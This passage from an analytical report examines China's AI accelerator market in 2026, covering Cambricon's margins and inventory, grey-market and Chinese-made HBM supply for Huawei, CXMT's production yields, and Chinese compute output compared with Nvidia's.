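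Gross margins can help separate the two explanations. A card that sells for 100 yuan and costs 45 yuan to make has a gross margin of 55%. If memory becomes 25 yuan more expensive and the chipmaker raises the price by the same amount, it still earns 55 yuan per card, but its margin falls to 44%. The margin increases if the price rises by a larger percentage than the cost.

Cambricon's margin rose to 59% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 数独社's commentary on the company's results, *寒武纪，把家底押给2027* (2026). 中财网 gives 56.53%, up 1.28 percentage points, which appears to compare the first nine months with the first half. If so, the margin was about 55.3% in the first half and 58.7% in the third quarter alone, so most of the improvement came in the quarter when Reuters' sources reported the price rises.

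Cambricon's margin rose, which means it earned more revenue per yuan of production cost. A company that only passed on cost increases would have a lower margin. 中财网 is therefore too cautious when it treats the higher margin as evidence that Cambricon is good at passing on its costs.

Caixin Global's *China's AI Chipmakers Are Turning Self-Reliance Into Sales* (2026) instead attributes Cambricon's strong first half, in which profit grew faster than revenue, to high sales, which helped the company cover its heavy research costs. High sales had the same effect in the third quarter, but this explains only part of the improvement. Net profit rose from about 33% of revenue a year earlier to 40%. Research spending fell by 2.6 percentage points as a share of revenue, according to Cambricon's quarterly report, 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), while the gross margin contributed more, rising by about 4.5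 points based on figures from 华泰证券 and 中财网.

Higher card prices may have improved the margin. Cambricon may also have sold more of its expensive products, or made its chips more cheaply as yields improved. The reported price rise for the unlaunched 690 could have affected third-quarter results only if selected customers were already receiving the chip at the new price.

### Cambricon's stocks and suppliers

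A bigger problem with using the margin as evidence is that it may not yet reflect the cost of much expensive memory. A company records the cost of materials when it sells the finished product, which can be long after it bought them.

Cambricon's margin of 56.53% implies that the products it sold in the first nine months of 2026 cost about 4.1 billion yuan to make. It started the year with inventory worth 4.9 billion yuan, so in principle it could have made everything it sold from materials it already owned in January. By the end of September its inventory had grown to 11.7 billion yuan, about two years' supply at the third quarter's rate of sales, although Cambricon plans to sell much more in 2027.

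The third-quarter margin may therefore reflect new card prices but old memory prices. If so, it will fall as cards made with the newer materials reach customers, unless Cambricon raises its prices again. If the margin stays near 59% once those cards have reached customers, scarcity will explain the price rises much better than cost.

Cambricon bought these materials with supply and cost problems in mind. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that the company increased its purchases in the second quarter to deal with higher prices. Its prepayments to suppliers rose from 0.7 billion yuan at the start of the year to 3.0 billion in September. The brokerage Shanxi Securities said the prepayments and stockpiling were meant to help Cambricon deliver on time while memory was in short supply, according to 凤凰网财经's *赚37亿元、现金流只进账2亿元，寒武纪怎么了？* (2026).

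It is not known how much of Cambricon's inventory is memory. Investors repeatedly asked the chairman, Chen Tianshi, for a breakdown at the third-quarter results meeting, but he did not give one. At the end of June, the inventory included 5.3 billion yuan of raw materials and 2.4 billion yuan of goods at outside processors, together 93% of the total. Finished products in storage had fallen from 353 million yuan to 85 million, or 1% of the total. 数独社 concludes that the inventory is mostly wafers and chips that still need packaging and testing.

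Cambricon had almost no finished products in stock, which suggests that it could sell nearly everything it finished, as one would expect if demand exceeded supply. Its large stock of unfinished material is also consistent with an HBM shortage, since logic dies cannot become accelerators without memory. But that stock could also have built up if Cambricon had plenty of memory and was waiting for logic dies or packaging, or if it was preparing for higher sales in 2027.

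Cambricon also recorded 502 million yuan of write-downs in the first nine months, mostly on inventory, compared with 87 million a year earlier. It said that raw materials it had bought as a strategic reserve were ageing. A write-down would be odd for HBM whose market price had risen several times over, so the ageing materials may be mostly other parts, or memory for older products. Chinese companies report these losses separately from the cost of sales, so they do not reduce the gross margin. Including them would lower Cambricon's nine-month margin from 56.5% to about 51%.

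Cambricon's bargaining power with its customers appears to have limits. At the end of September it held only 141 million yuan in advance payments from them, equal to 4% of its revenue for the quarter and down from 188 million in June. Micron's customers, by contrast, had committed large deposits. Although Cambricon was paying its own suppliers early, it received little in advance, perhaps because it depends so heavily on one large customer.

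### Results at other chipmakers

MetaX's (沐曦股份) results also suggest that costs were not rising faster than prices. It lost 789 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1.64 billion, according to its annual report summary (沐曦股份, 2026). For the first nine months of 2026 it forecast a profit of 587 million to 717 million yuan, after a loss of 346 million in the same period of 2025. Its revenue more than doubled, to between 2.5 billion and 3.1 billion yuan, according to *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (中国证券报, 2026).

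MetaX's revenue therefore grew by about 1.3 billion to 1.9 billion yuan, and its result improved by 0.9 billion to 1.1 billion. If the low end of one forecast goes with the low end of the other, and the high end with the high end, 57% to 71% of the additional revenue became profit. That would be difficult for a company whose memory costs used up most of its price increases.

Factors other than higher prices for the same products could have raised MetaX's profit. The company had begun volume sales of a new GPU, the C600, by June, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). One-off gains could also have contributed. MetaX's forecast gives a range for the final result but no gross margin.

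中国证券报 reports that third-quarter revenue at Hygon, a Chinese maker of server processors and AI accelerators, rose by 15.6% from the second quarter while net profit fell by 5.7%. Profit dropped from about 22% of revenue to 18%. Higher memory costs could be one reason, but so could higher spending on research or staff. Hygon was not among the companies that Reuters' sources named, and it sells a different mix of products, so its results are a poor guide to those companies' costs.

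The best evidence of scarcity at Iluvatar CoreX is its decision to supply ByteDance with GPUs it had planned to use itself. A company has little reason to do this if it can easily make more. Iluvatar CoreX also had good reason to ask for a higher price, even if its costs had not changed.

### Which part was scarce

A shortage of parts other than memory can also raise card prices. 数独社 cites an unnamed industry estimate that SMIC could make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 with its N+2 process, while Chinese customers wanted 4.2 million. SMIC would then fall 1.6 million chips, or 38%, short of demand. Huawei would receive about 43% of SMIC's capacity and Cambricon about 11%.

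If this estimate is right, logic dies were also in short supply, and cheaper HBM would not have ended the shortage of cards. But the estimate conflicts with SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast that SMIC would have more than enough capacity for Huawei, and with Epoch AI's view that HBM was the main limit on Huawei's output. The estimate also covers only N+2, while Huawei's 950 chips probably use the newer N+3 process, so it may apply more to Cambricon's supply than to that of the 950DT.

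If memory was the scarce part, high card prices may themselves have raised its price, because chipmakers can offer more for smuggled memory when customers pay more for cards. Suppose a chipmaker has logic dies ready and can sell each finished card for $37,255, but has no HBM. The dies earn nothing unused, so it would be better off paying up to about $9,000 for each of four stacks, minus the remaining costs of packaging and assembly.

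The broker's $4,000 would then partly result from demand for AI chips in China. A chipmaker would still be paying more for memory, and could truthfully tell customers that this had forced it to raise prices.

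## Smuggled memory and Chinese-made HBM, August to December 2026

Huawei has told some customers that its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, although US rules bar both companies from selling HBM to China. It has also asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The Information reported both claims in *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, after speaking to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know the company's supply chain. Stan (2026) repeated the report in early November in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*.

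Huawei's stockpile of Korean memory from 2024 was probably close to running out by then. Huawei could replace it with memory from the grey market or from Chinese factories, which were only starting to make HBM3E.

### Memory for the Ascend 960DT

Huawei has announced 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT, which is due in the first quarter of 2027. That is twice the capacity of the larger 950DT and 2.4 times its bandwidth.

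An HBM3E stack typically holds 24 GB with eight layers of DRAM and 36 GB with twelve, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei could therefore reach 288 GB with eight 36 GB stacks or twelve 24 GB stacks. Eight stacks would each have to deliver 1.2 TB/s, near the top speed of HBM3E, while twelve would need only 0.8 TB/s each, which even HBM3 can reach. But twelve stacks are hard to fit along the edges of the logic dies, and Nvidia's Blackwell has only eight, so eight 36 GB stacks seem more likely.

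CXMT would struggle to supply these, because it is probably still limited to eight-layer stacks and its HBM3E performs more like HBM3 in tests. Eight 24 GB stacks running at HBM3 speed would give the 960DT 192 GB of memory and about 6.6 TB/s of bandwidth, roughly two thirds of what Huawei announced. The Information's account is therefore technically plausible. Huawei could also launch a version with less memory first, as it appears to have done with the 950DT.

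A launch of 100,000 cards, with eight stacks each, would need 800,000 stacks of foreign memory. These would cost $3.2 billion at the $4,000 per stack that a broker quoted to The Information. If Huawei can't find Korean memory on that scale, it will probably deliver few 960DTs in the first months, whatever date it sets for the launch.

### Customers who supply their own memory

Customers can't add HBM to a finished card, because the stacks go onto the interposer beside the logic dies when the chip is packaged. They would have to deliver their memory to the packaging factory well before they received any cards. They would also have to agree with Huawei on who pays for the good logic dies lost when a bad stack ruins a package. Grey-market stacks are more likely to be faulty, and nobody guarantees them.

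The arrangement would also move the price risk from Huawei to its customers. At $4,000 a stack, the memory for one 960DT would cost $32,000, not much less than the $37,255 that Huawei was quoting in September for a complete 950DT card. A customer that agreed a price for the rest of the card in the autumn would not know the full cost until it had found the memory. It is not known how much Huawei would take off the price of a card in return.

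Buying separately could make the memory more expensive too. Huawei can bargain as a very large buyer, while its customers would bid against one another for the same stacks. The customers would have no legal advantage over Huawei, since the US rules treat all companies headquartered in China, and their foreign subsidiaries, the same way.

### Prices on the grey market

The smuggled memory reaches China inside other chip packages. A unit cost $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* reports that each unit is one stack and that the buyers are mostly Huawei's customers.

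If the earlier price was $500, the price rose eightfold in a year. The average price of DRAM worldwide rose about 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter, so the general shortage could explain much of the increase but probably not all of it. The stockpile was also running down, which would have sent more Chinese buyers to the grey market.

Stan writes that many smuggled stacks crack or warp on the way, and part of the grey-market price covers these losses. If half the stacks were lost, a smuggler would have to recover the cost of two stacks from every one sold. Neither the broker nor The Information's other sources gave a loss rate, so it is impossible to separate the cost of these losses from profit.

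A high price is also a poor measure of how much smuggled memory gets through, because prices rise both when more buyers want it and when less of it arrives.

### How much memory gets through

The Information itself said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. TechRadar objected that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The objection is a good one about volumes, but it matters less for the claim about the 960DT, because The Information also spoke to Huawei customers, who would know what Huawei had told them.

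Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements can be true even if the companies' memory ends up in Huawei's chips, because a manufacturer may not know where a stack goes after the first buyer resells it.

The only numerical estimate comes from Epoch AI, which treated unusually high revenue at two Taiwanese companies, CoAsia and Faraday, as sales of smuggled HBM. SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that the two were involved in getting Samsung's HBM to China. Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar.

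Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 950DTs for 2026 corresponds to 7.7 million GB of smuggled memory for Huawei. Epoch AI gives Huawei 80% of the smuggled memory, so the total is 9.6 million GB, worth about $144 million at the assumed $15 per GB. Huawei's share would be enough for only 27,000 960DTs.

This method's price of $15 per GB is probably too low for 2026. At that price, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which matches the "several hundred dollars" of late 2025 but is a small fraction of $4,000. If the $144 million had bought memory at $4,000 a stack, Huawei's share would have been enough for about 7,200 cards instead of 80,000. The 7,200 figure is too low, because the two companies would have sold the memory before smugglers added their margins. But the companies are unlikely to have kept charging 2025 prices during the worst memory shortage in years.

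The other problem is that higher memory prices alone raised distributors' revenue. A distributor that sold the same amount of ordinary, legal DRAM as a year earlier could have had several times the revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's method would count some of that increase as smuggling unless the baseline it uses for normal revenue rose with prices.

SemiAnalysis also believed by September 2025 that the trade through CoAsia and Faraday had stopped. In February 2026 AI Frontiers described the leak as apparently contained, although it still urged BIS to act. The Information's report suggests that other people have since taken up the trade. If so, the revenues of CoAsia and Faraday would be a poor guide to it. Epoch AI asks readers to treat its speculative estimate as a scenario, and the estimate should probably carry even less weight for 2026 than for 2025.

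US rules may already forbid this trade. Under the December 2024 rule, memory packaged with a processor falls under the processor rules only if the package's main function is processing. TechRadar argues that this is hard to claim for a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. In November, the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Whether they reduce memory smuggling will depend on which chips they cover, because a rule for powerful AI chips would miss packages with weak processors.

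### CXMT begins production

CXMT began trial production of HBM3E in August 2026. In trial production, also called risk production, a manufacturer makes small batches before it has shown that the process works reliably. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported the trial production and said it could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI processors.

Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, are testing the memory with their processors. They could begin using it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests go well, according to Tom's Hardware.

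Two unnamed people told Reuters that CXMT would start producing HBM3E even though only 20% to 30% of it was usable (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 28 October 2026). They put SK Hynix's yield at around 70%. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT was starting early because Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output.

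CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard one and an updated one meant to improve yield. One source said the company's HBM3E would cost more than comparable foreign products. Neither CXMT nor SK Hynix commented.

Investment banks disagree about CXMT's HBM3E yield. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) reports that Nomura put it at about 25% on 3 December, and that Morgan Stanley wrote two days later that CXMT had begun mass production in November with a yield of about 40%. Nomura's figure is for stacks that have passed final testing. Morgan Stanley's may leave out some later losses, which would explain much of the difference.

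The term "mass production" may also mislead, since Downing still saw no volume production of Chinese HBM in late November. CXMT could have started its production line that month and had very little to deliver.

This timing makes it unlikely that CXMT's HBM3E went into the first 950DTs. With the five-month lag Epoch AI assumes, a wafer started in August 2026 would end up in a chip in January 2027, and one started in November would take until April. But Huawei and China Telecom already had a 950DT cluster running in September. So the memory in those cards was probably foreign, or came from earlier, small batches of Chinese HBM.

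CXMT's memory may also be barely fast enough for the 950DT. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. If this refers to bandwidth, a CXMT stack delivers less than about 1,040 GB/s, the midpoint between HBM3's 819 GB/s and the fastest HBM3E's 1,254 GB/s. The 950DT needs about 1,000 GB/s from each of its four stacks to reach 4 TB/s. At HBM3 speed, the four stacks would deliver 3.3 TB/s.

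### How the losses multiply

HBM manufacturers lose output at two stages, making the DRAM dies and stacking them. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short item on a Hungarian hardware site, puts CXMT's yield at 30% for the dies and 70% for stacking. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of 21%, close to the bottom of Reuters' range.

The sourcing for the split is weak. HardverFokusz.hu credits Reuters, but Reuters' article gives only the overall yield, and the HardverFokusz.hu item is garbled. The split is consistent with the view of Patel and colleagues that the worst losses in HBM occur on the wafer, before stacking.

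Suppose a wafer has room for 480 dies, enough for 60 stacks of eight (the real number depends on the size of CXMT's dies). If 30% of the dies work, CXMT has 144 good ones, enough for 18 stacks. If 70% of those stacks work, it gets 12.6 good stacks per wafer. At an overall yield of 70%, SK Hynix would get 42 from the same wafer, so CXMT would need 3.3 wafers for every one that SK Hynix needs.

| Overall yield | Who gave it | Good stacks per wafer | Wafers for 1,000 950DTs | Wafers compared with SK Hynix |
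|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reuters, low end | 12 | 333 | 3.5 times |
| 21% | Calculated from HardverFokusz.hu | 12.6 | 317 | 3.3 times |
| 25% | Nomura, cited by 장 | 15 | 267 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | Reuters, high end | 18 | 222 | 2.3 times |
| 40% | Morgan Stanley, cited by 장 | 24 | 167 | 1.8 times |
| 70% | SK Hynix's yield, from Reuters | 42 | 95 | The same |

The table assumes four stacks per card and no further losses when the memory and logic are joined. It also assumes that SK Hynix and CXMT get the same number of dies from each wafer. If CXMT's dies are larger because its manufacturing process is older, CXMT would need even more wafers.

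The calculation holds only if CXMT tests its dies and throws away the bad ones before stacking. Without testing, only about one stack in 15,000 would have eight working dies (0.3 to the eighth power). Testing keeps bad dies from ruining stacks, but a failure during stacking still destroys eight good dies.

If the risk is the same for every layer, a stacking yield of 70% for eight layers means each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. With twelve layers, the stacking yield would fall to about 59% and the overall yield from 21% to 18%. Each stack would also need 50% more dies. This is another reason to doubt that CXMT can soon supply twelve-layer stacks for the 960DT.

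The split also fits Nomura's overall yield estimate of 25% better than Morgan Stanley's 40%. If only 30% of the dies worked, even perfect stacking could not raise the overall yield above 30%. To reach 40% with the same stacking yield, CXMT would have had to raise its die yield from 30% to 57% in a few weeks, which is possible if the updated version of the memory fixed a major flaw.

### Why CXMT would start with such low yields

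HBM yields are normally low when production starts. Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of 10% to 20% when they began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, according to a Chinese report that 장 cites. Neither company publishes its HBM3E yield, so these figures and the current 70% are outside estimates.

CXMT gives up a lot of ordinary DRAM to make HBM. By Micron's figure, a gigabyte of HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. If that ratio holds for a company with SK Hynix's yields, and CXMT needs 3.3 times as many wafers as such a company, CXMT gives up about ten gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it makes.

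If ordinary DRAM sells for, say, $10 per GB, CXMT would have to charge about $100 per GB for HBM to earn the same revenue from a wafer, or $2,400 for a 24 GB stack. No buyer with access to SK Hynix would pay that, but it is well below the grey-market price of $4,000. With a yield of 40%, the price could fall to about $1,260. High grey-market prices may have made it worthwhile for CXMT to start production at yields that would bankrupt an HBM maker elsewhere. At those prices, Chinese HBM also need not be cheap to win customers, and Chinese card prices may stay high even as supply grows.

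Pressure from the government or customers could have the same effect. Reuters describes the push for Chinese AI processors as government-backed, and CXMT could accept lower earnings on HBM while ordinary DRAM brings in plenty of money. CXMT's share of worldwide DRAM revenue doubled in a year to 10% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint.

Higher yields could increase CXMT's output faster than new production lines could. 장 cites a Chinese industry forecast that its yield will reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. A rise from 21% to 60% would multiply output by 2.9. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 55,000 in 2027, a 1.8-fold increase. Together, the higher yield and added capacity would multiply output by more than five.

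CXMT also needs a packaging plant to stack these dies into HBM. It is building one in Shanghai for 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion), but the opening has reportedly slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. A further delay could hold back deliveries even if the die yield improves on schedule.

### Equipment under export controls

US controls affect CXMT mostly at the wafer stage. Epoch AI lists the machines China needs to stack chips and notes whether export rules cover them. The list is for hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder bumps, but makers of ordinary HBM need many of the same machines.

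| Step | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes for vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research's machines only |
| Filling the vias with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Fixing wafers to temporary carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
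| Inspecting the joined layers | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Making vias is an especially large part of producing HBM. HardverFokusz.hu reports that CXMT puts 3,000 of them in each layer. Separate controls cover equipment for making advanced DRAM, and Reuters reports that CXMT lacks access to some of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

The controls thus fall mainly on the stage where CXMT appears to lose most of its output, but this does not prove that they caused the losses. CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024, and even a manufacturer with every machine it wanted would have low yields in its first months. The effect of the controls should become clearer in 2027. If CXMT's die yield stays low after a year of production while its stacking improves, missing equipment will be a more convincing explanation than inexperience.

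China has an advantage in the later steps. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, so engineers there have a lot of experience joining and testing chips. China is also developing its own versions of some machines.

### The smaller makers

XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, is the only Chinese HBM supplier besides CXMT in Epoch AI's model for 2026. On the model's assumptions, it would supply about 12% of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM. Even if XMC supplied twice as much, it would not make up for a delay of a few months at CXMT.

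Epoch AI expects SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, along with XMC and the Fujian DRAM maker JHICC. Huawei's reported joint venture with SwaySure, which Huawei denies, could give it a supplier that does not have to divide its output among rival chip designers. But there are no public figures for any HBM from SwaySure.

CXMT will probably remain the main supplier for years. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, about 20% of its DRAM capacity, up from less than 9% in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the number of HBM wafers could reach ten times the 2026 level by 2030. Some estimates put the DRAM capacity of all Chinese makers at 1.4 million wafers a month by then, but most of those wafers would go into ordinary memory.

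Even with this growth, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, down from 73 times in 2026.

### Huawei's own HBM design

Huawei is due to present a paper on custom HBM in February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading conference on chip design. In custom HBM, the company that designs the processor also helps design the memory stack, usually its base die.

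According to Epoch AI, Nvidia plans to move some of the circuits that control memory from the logic die to the base die, which leaves more room for arithmetic. Nvidia claims 25% more area for computing, as well as 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E. The extra room would be even more useful to Huawei, which uses small logic dies and can't get the densest manufacturing processes. The paper will show whether Huawei's design works the same way.

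Papers at ISSCC usually include measurements from working chips. If Huawei's paper does, it will be good evidence that the company can design HBM and have samples made. Huawei's claim that the HiBL and HiZQ memories are its own would also be more credible, although the paper may cover a different design from the memory in the 950DT.

However, a conference paper needs only a few good samples, which a manufacturer can get even if it discards nearly everything it makes. The paper could therefore appear on time even if Huawei were far from mass production. A better base die would not increase Huawei's supply of the DRAM dies stacked on top of it. Judging how close Huawei is to mass production would require knowing who makes those DRAM dies, how many wafers they start each month and how many stacks pass the final test.

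## What dearer chips do to China's supply of computing power

DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, would be one of the largest known clusters of Huawei AI chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek's contract price is unknown, but at the prices Huawei quoted, the rise between July and September would add about 7 to 13 billion yuan to the cost of the cards, bringing it to 40 billion.

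Waiting for the cards could hurt DeepSeek more than the price rise. A shortage of high-end memory and other parts limited production of the 950DT in 2026 to hundreds of thousands, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). Huawei also had other customers to supply and wanted to export a few cards, so DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. The order equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

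By DeepSeek's December figures, a 950DT brings in about 86,000 yuan a month in revenue, before electricity and other costs. Even the largest price increase, about 83,000 yuan per card, is less than that. A card that arrives six months late costs DeepSeek about 500,000 yuan in revenue if the company has enough customers to keep the card busy.

DeepSeek plans to use these chips to run its models but not to train them. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after engineers sent by Huawei could not complete a training run. A shortage of 950DTs therefore affects how many users DeepSeek can serve more than how quickly it can develop new models.

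Iluvatar CoreX diverted some GPUs from its own use to ByteDance while doubling its 2026 deliveries to the company to 100,000. The diverted GPUs add to ByteDance's computing power but not to China's total. The source who told Reuters about them did not say how many there were.

### Who gets the cards

If memory limits how many cards chipmakers can make, higher prices mainly affect which buyers get them. A company with a fixed budget can buy 17% fewer cards after a 20% price rise, and a third fewer after a 50% rise. The cards it can no longer afford go to other buyers. ByteDance's reported 2026 budget of 85 billion yuan for AI processors would buy 340,000 950DTs at the September quote, compared with 410,000 to 510,000 at the July quotes.

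The largest companies were still increasing their budgets. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China's AI capital spending will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, with ByteDance's larger plan contributing most to the growth. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times its level a year earlier. Part of this growth pays for higher prices, so the companies' computing power will grow less than their spending.

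China's big technology companies cannot keep raising their budgets at this rate for long. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group concludes that a lack of finance, as well as the shortage of chips, limits China's AI spending. Chinese AI companies rely mainly on bank loans and selling shares, so a fall in the stock market would leave them less able to pay the new prices, and smaller companies would probably be the first to stop buying.

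### Cloud and model prices

DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited its V4-Pro service, and that it expected to cut the service's price sharply once Huawei's large Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). A late delivery would therefore keep the price high for longer.

The higher price of each card matters much less to DeepSeek. If a card lasts four years, an increase of 42,000 to 83,000 yuan adds 1.2 to 2.4 yuan to its hourly cost, or 1% to 2% of the revenue DeepSeek earns from it. A company that rents out machines is less able to absorb the increase. At the rent that 中财网 lists for a 950DT machine, each card brings in about 15 yuan an hour. The same increase would take 8% to 15% of that, so the company would have good reason to pass it on to customers.

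Better software can also make a model cheaper to use even as cards get more expensive. Tencent's Hy4 Flash model costs 95% less to run than its predecessor, according to a short investor digest from 中财网 that doesn't separate savings in computing from other savings. If a card costs 50% more but produces 20 times as many answers, its cost per answer still falls by more than 90%.

Average rental prices would not show the effect of the shortage clearly, because an operator may have idle older machines while its customers wait for 950DTs. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time. Other speakers described mismatches across GPU models, regions and times of day, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

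Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned in November that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%, then recover to 50% or more by 2028. He blamed new US limits on computing power rather than the price of Chinese cards. Alibaba designs its own chips, and Wu expects Chinese computing power to become the main source of the cloud division's growth, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. But these chips need memory too, and Wu acknowledged that the supply chain was still uncertain.

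### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

Epoch AI calculates these H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Both versions of the Ascend 950 perform about 1,000 trillion, so each counts as roughly half an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's instead. Subtracting the 950s from Huawei's total leaves about 340,000 H100-equivalents for the 430,000 910Cs, or 0.79 each, so the older 910C counts for more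 than the 950.

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (calculated) | Share of Huawei's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 510,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |

Most of the second group are 910Cs that depend on the old stockpile of Samsung memory. Once that runs out, Huawei will have to replace almost two fifths of its computing output to keep the total from falling.

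With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output is about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. But Nvidia's output would grow to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia if output is measured in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. On that measure, the output of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM equals 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

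Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and what its chips do with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

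In Epoch AI's forecast, the gap in HBM shrinks by a factor of almost seven, because CXMT uses far more wafers for HBM and wastes fewer of them, while Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls from 52% to 44%. The total gap in computing power is the HBM gap multiplied by the gap in computing power per gigabyte. This total only halves, because each gigabyte in an Nvidia chip supports much more arithmetic by 2028.

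Most of Nvidia's chips in 2028 would be Rubin Ultras. Epoch AI assumes each performs 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and has 256 GB of memory, or about 148 trillion operations a second per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960, with 4,000 trillion operations a second and 288 GB, performs about 14 trillion per gigabyte. Huawei could put less memory on each chip and make more chips, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's capacity could become the bottleneck instead of memory.

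The forecast for 2028 depends heavily on the Rubin Ultra's memory. Early reports described the chip as having 1 TB, while later ones mentioned versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM was scarce. At 1 TB, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory, and its lead in computing power would fall from about 100 times to about 25 times. Better Chinese yields would reduce the lead further, but Nvidia would still be far ahead.

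### What the comparison leaves out

H100-equivalents measure chips' theoretical computing performance and leave out memory, the links between chips and software quality. Huawei connects many more chips in one system than Nvidia does, which can make up for some of the weakness of each chip. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's, which lowers performance in practice.

The estimate also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers. Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026. If each matched the reported speed of the 690, they would add about 350,000 H100-equivalents and raise the Chinese total from 3.8% of Nvidia's output to 5.4%. The real addition would be smaller, because many of the chips are older models and Cambricon may miss its target.

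Foreign chips make a larger difference to China's supply of computing power. Chinese companies began receiving Nvidia H200s in August 2026, according to Rhodium Group, which cites the Financial Times. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and provides about as much computing power as two 950DTs. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries and buy smuggled ones.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, includes all of these sources. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, and finds a gap of about 6 times for 2027. Epoch AI's 25-fold gap is between one year's output from Nvidia and from Huawei, and many of Nvidia's chips go outside the US. That figure is a good measure of how far Huawei is behind Nvidia, but it greatly exaggerates how much less computing power Chinese AI companies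 have than American ones.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict limits on rented computing power, smuggling and H200 sales would widen the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. If the US total stays the same, these sources provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Under strict limits, the price and supply of Huawei's cards would matter far more than they do now, because buyers would have few alternatives.

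### The argument over export controls

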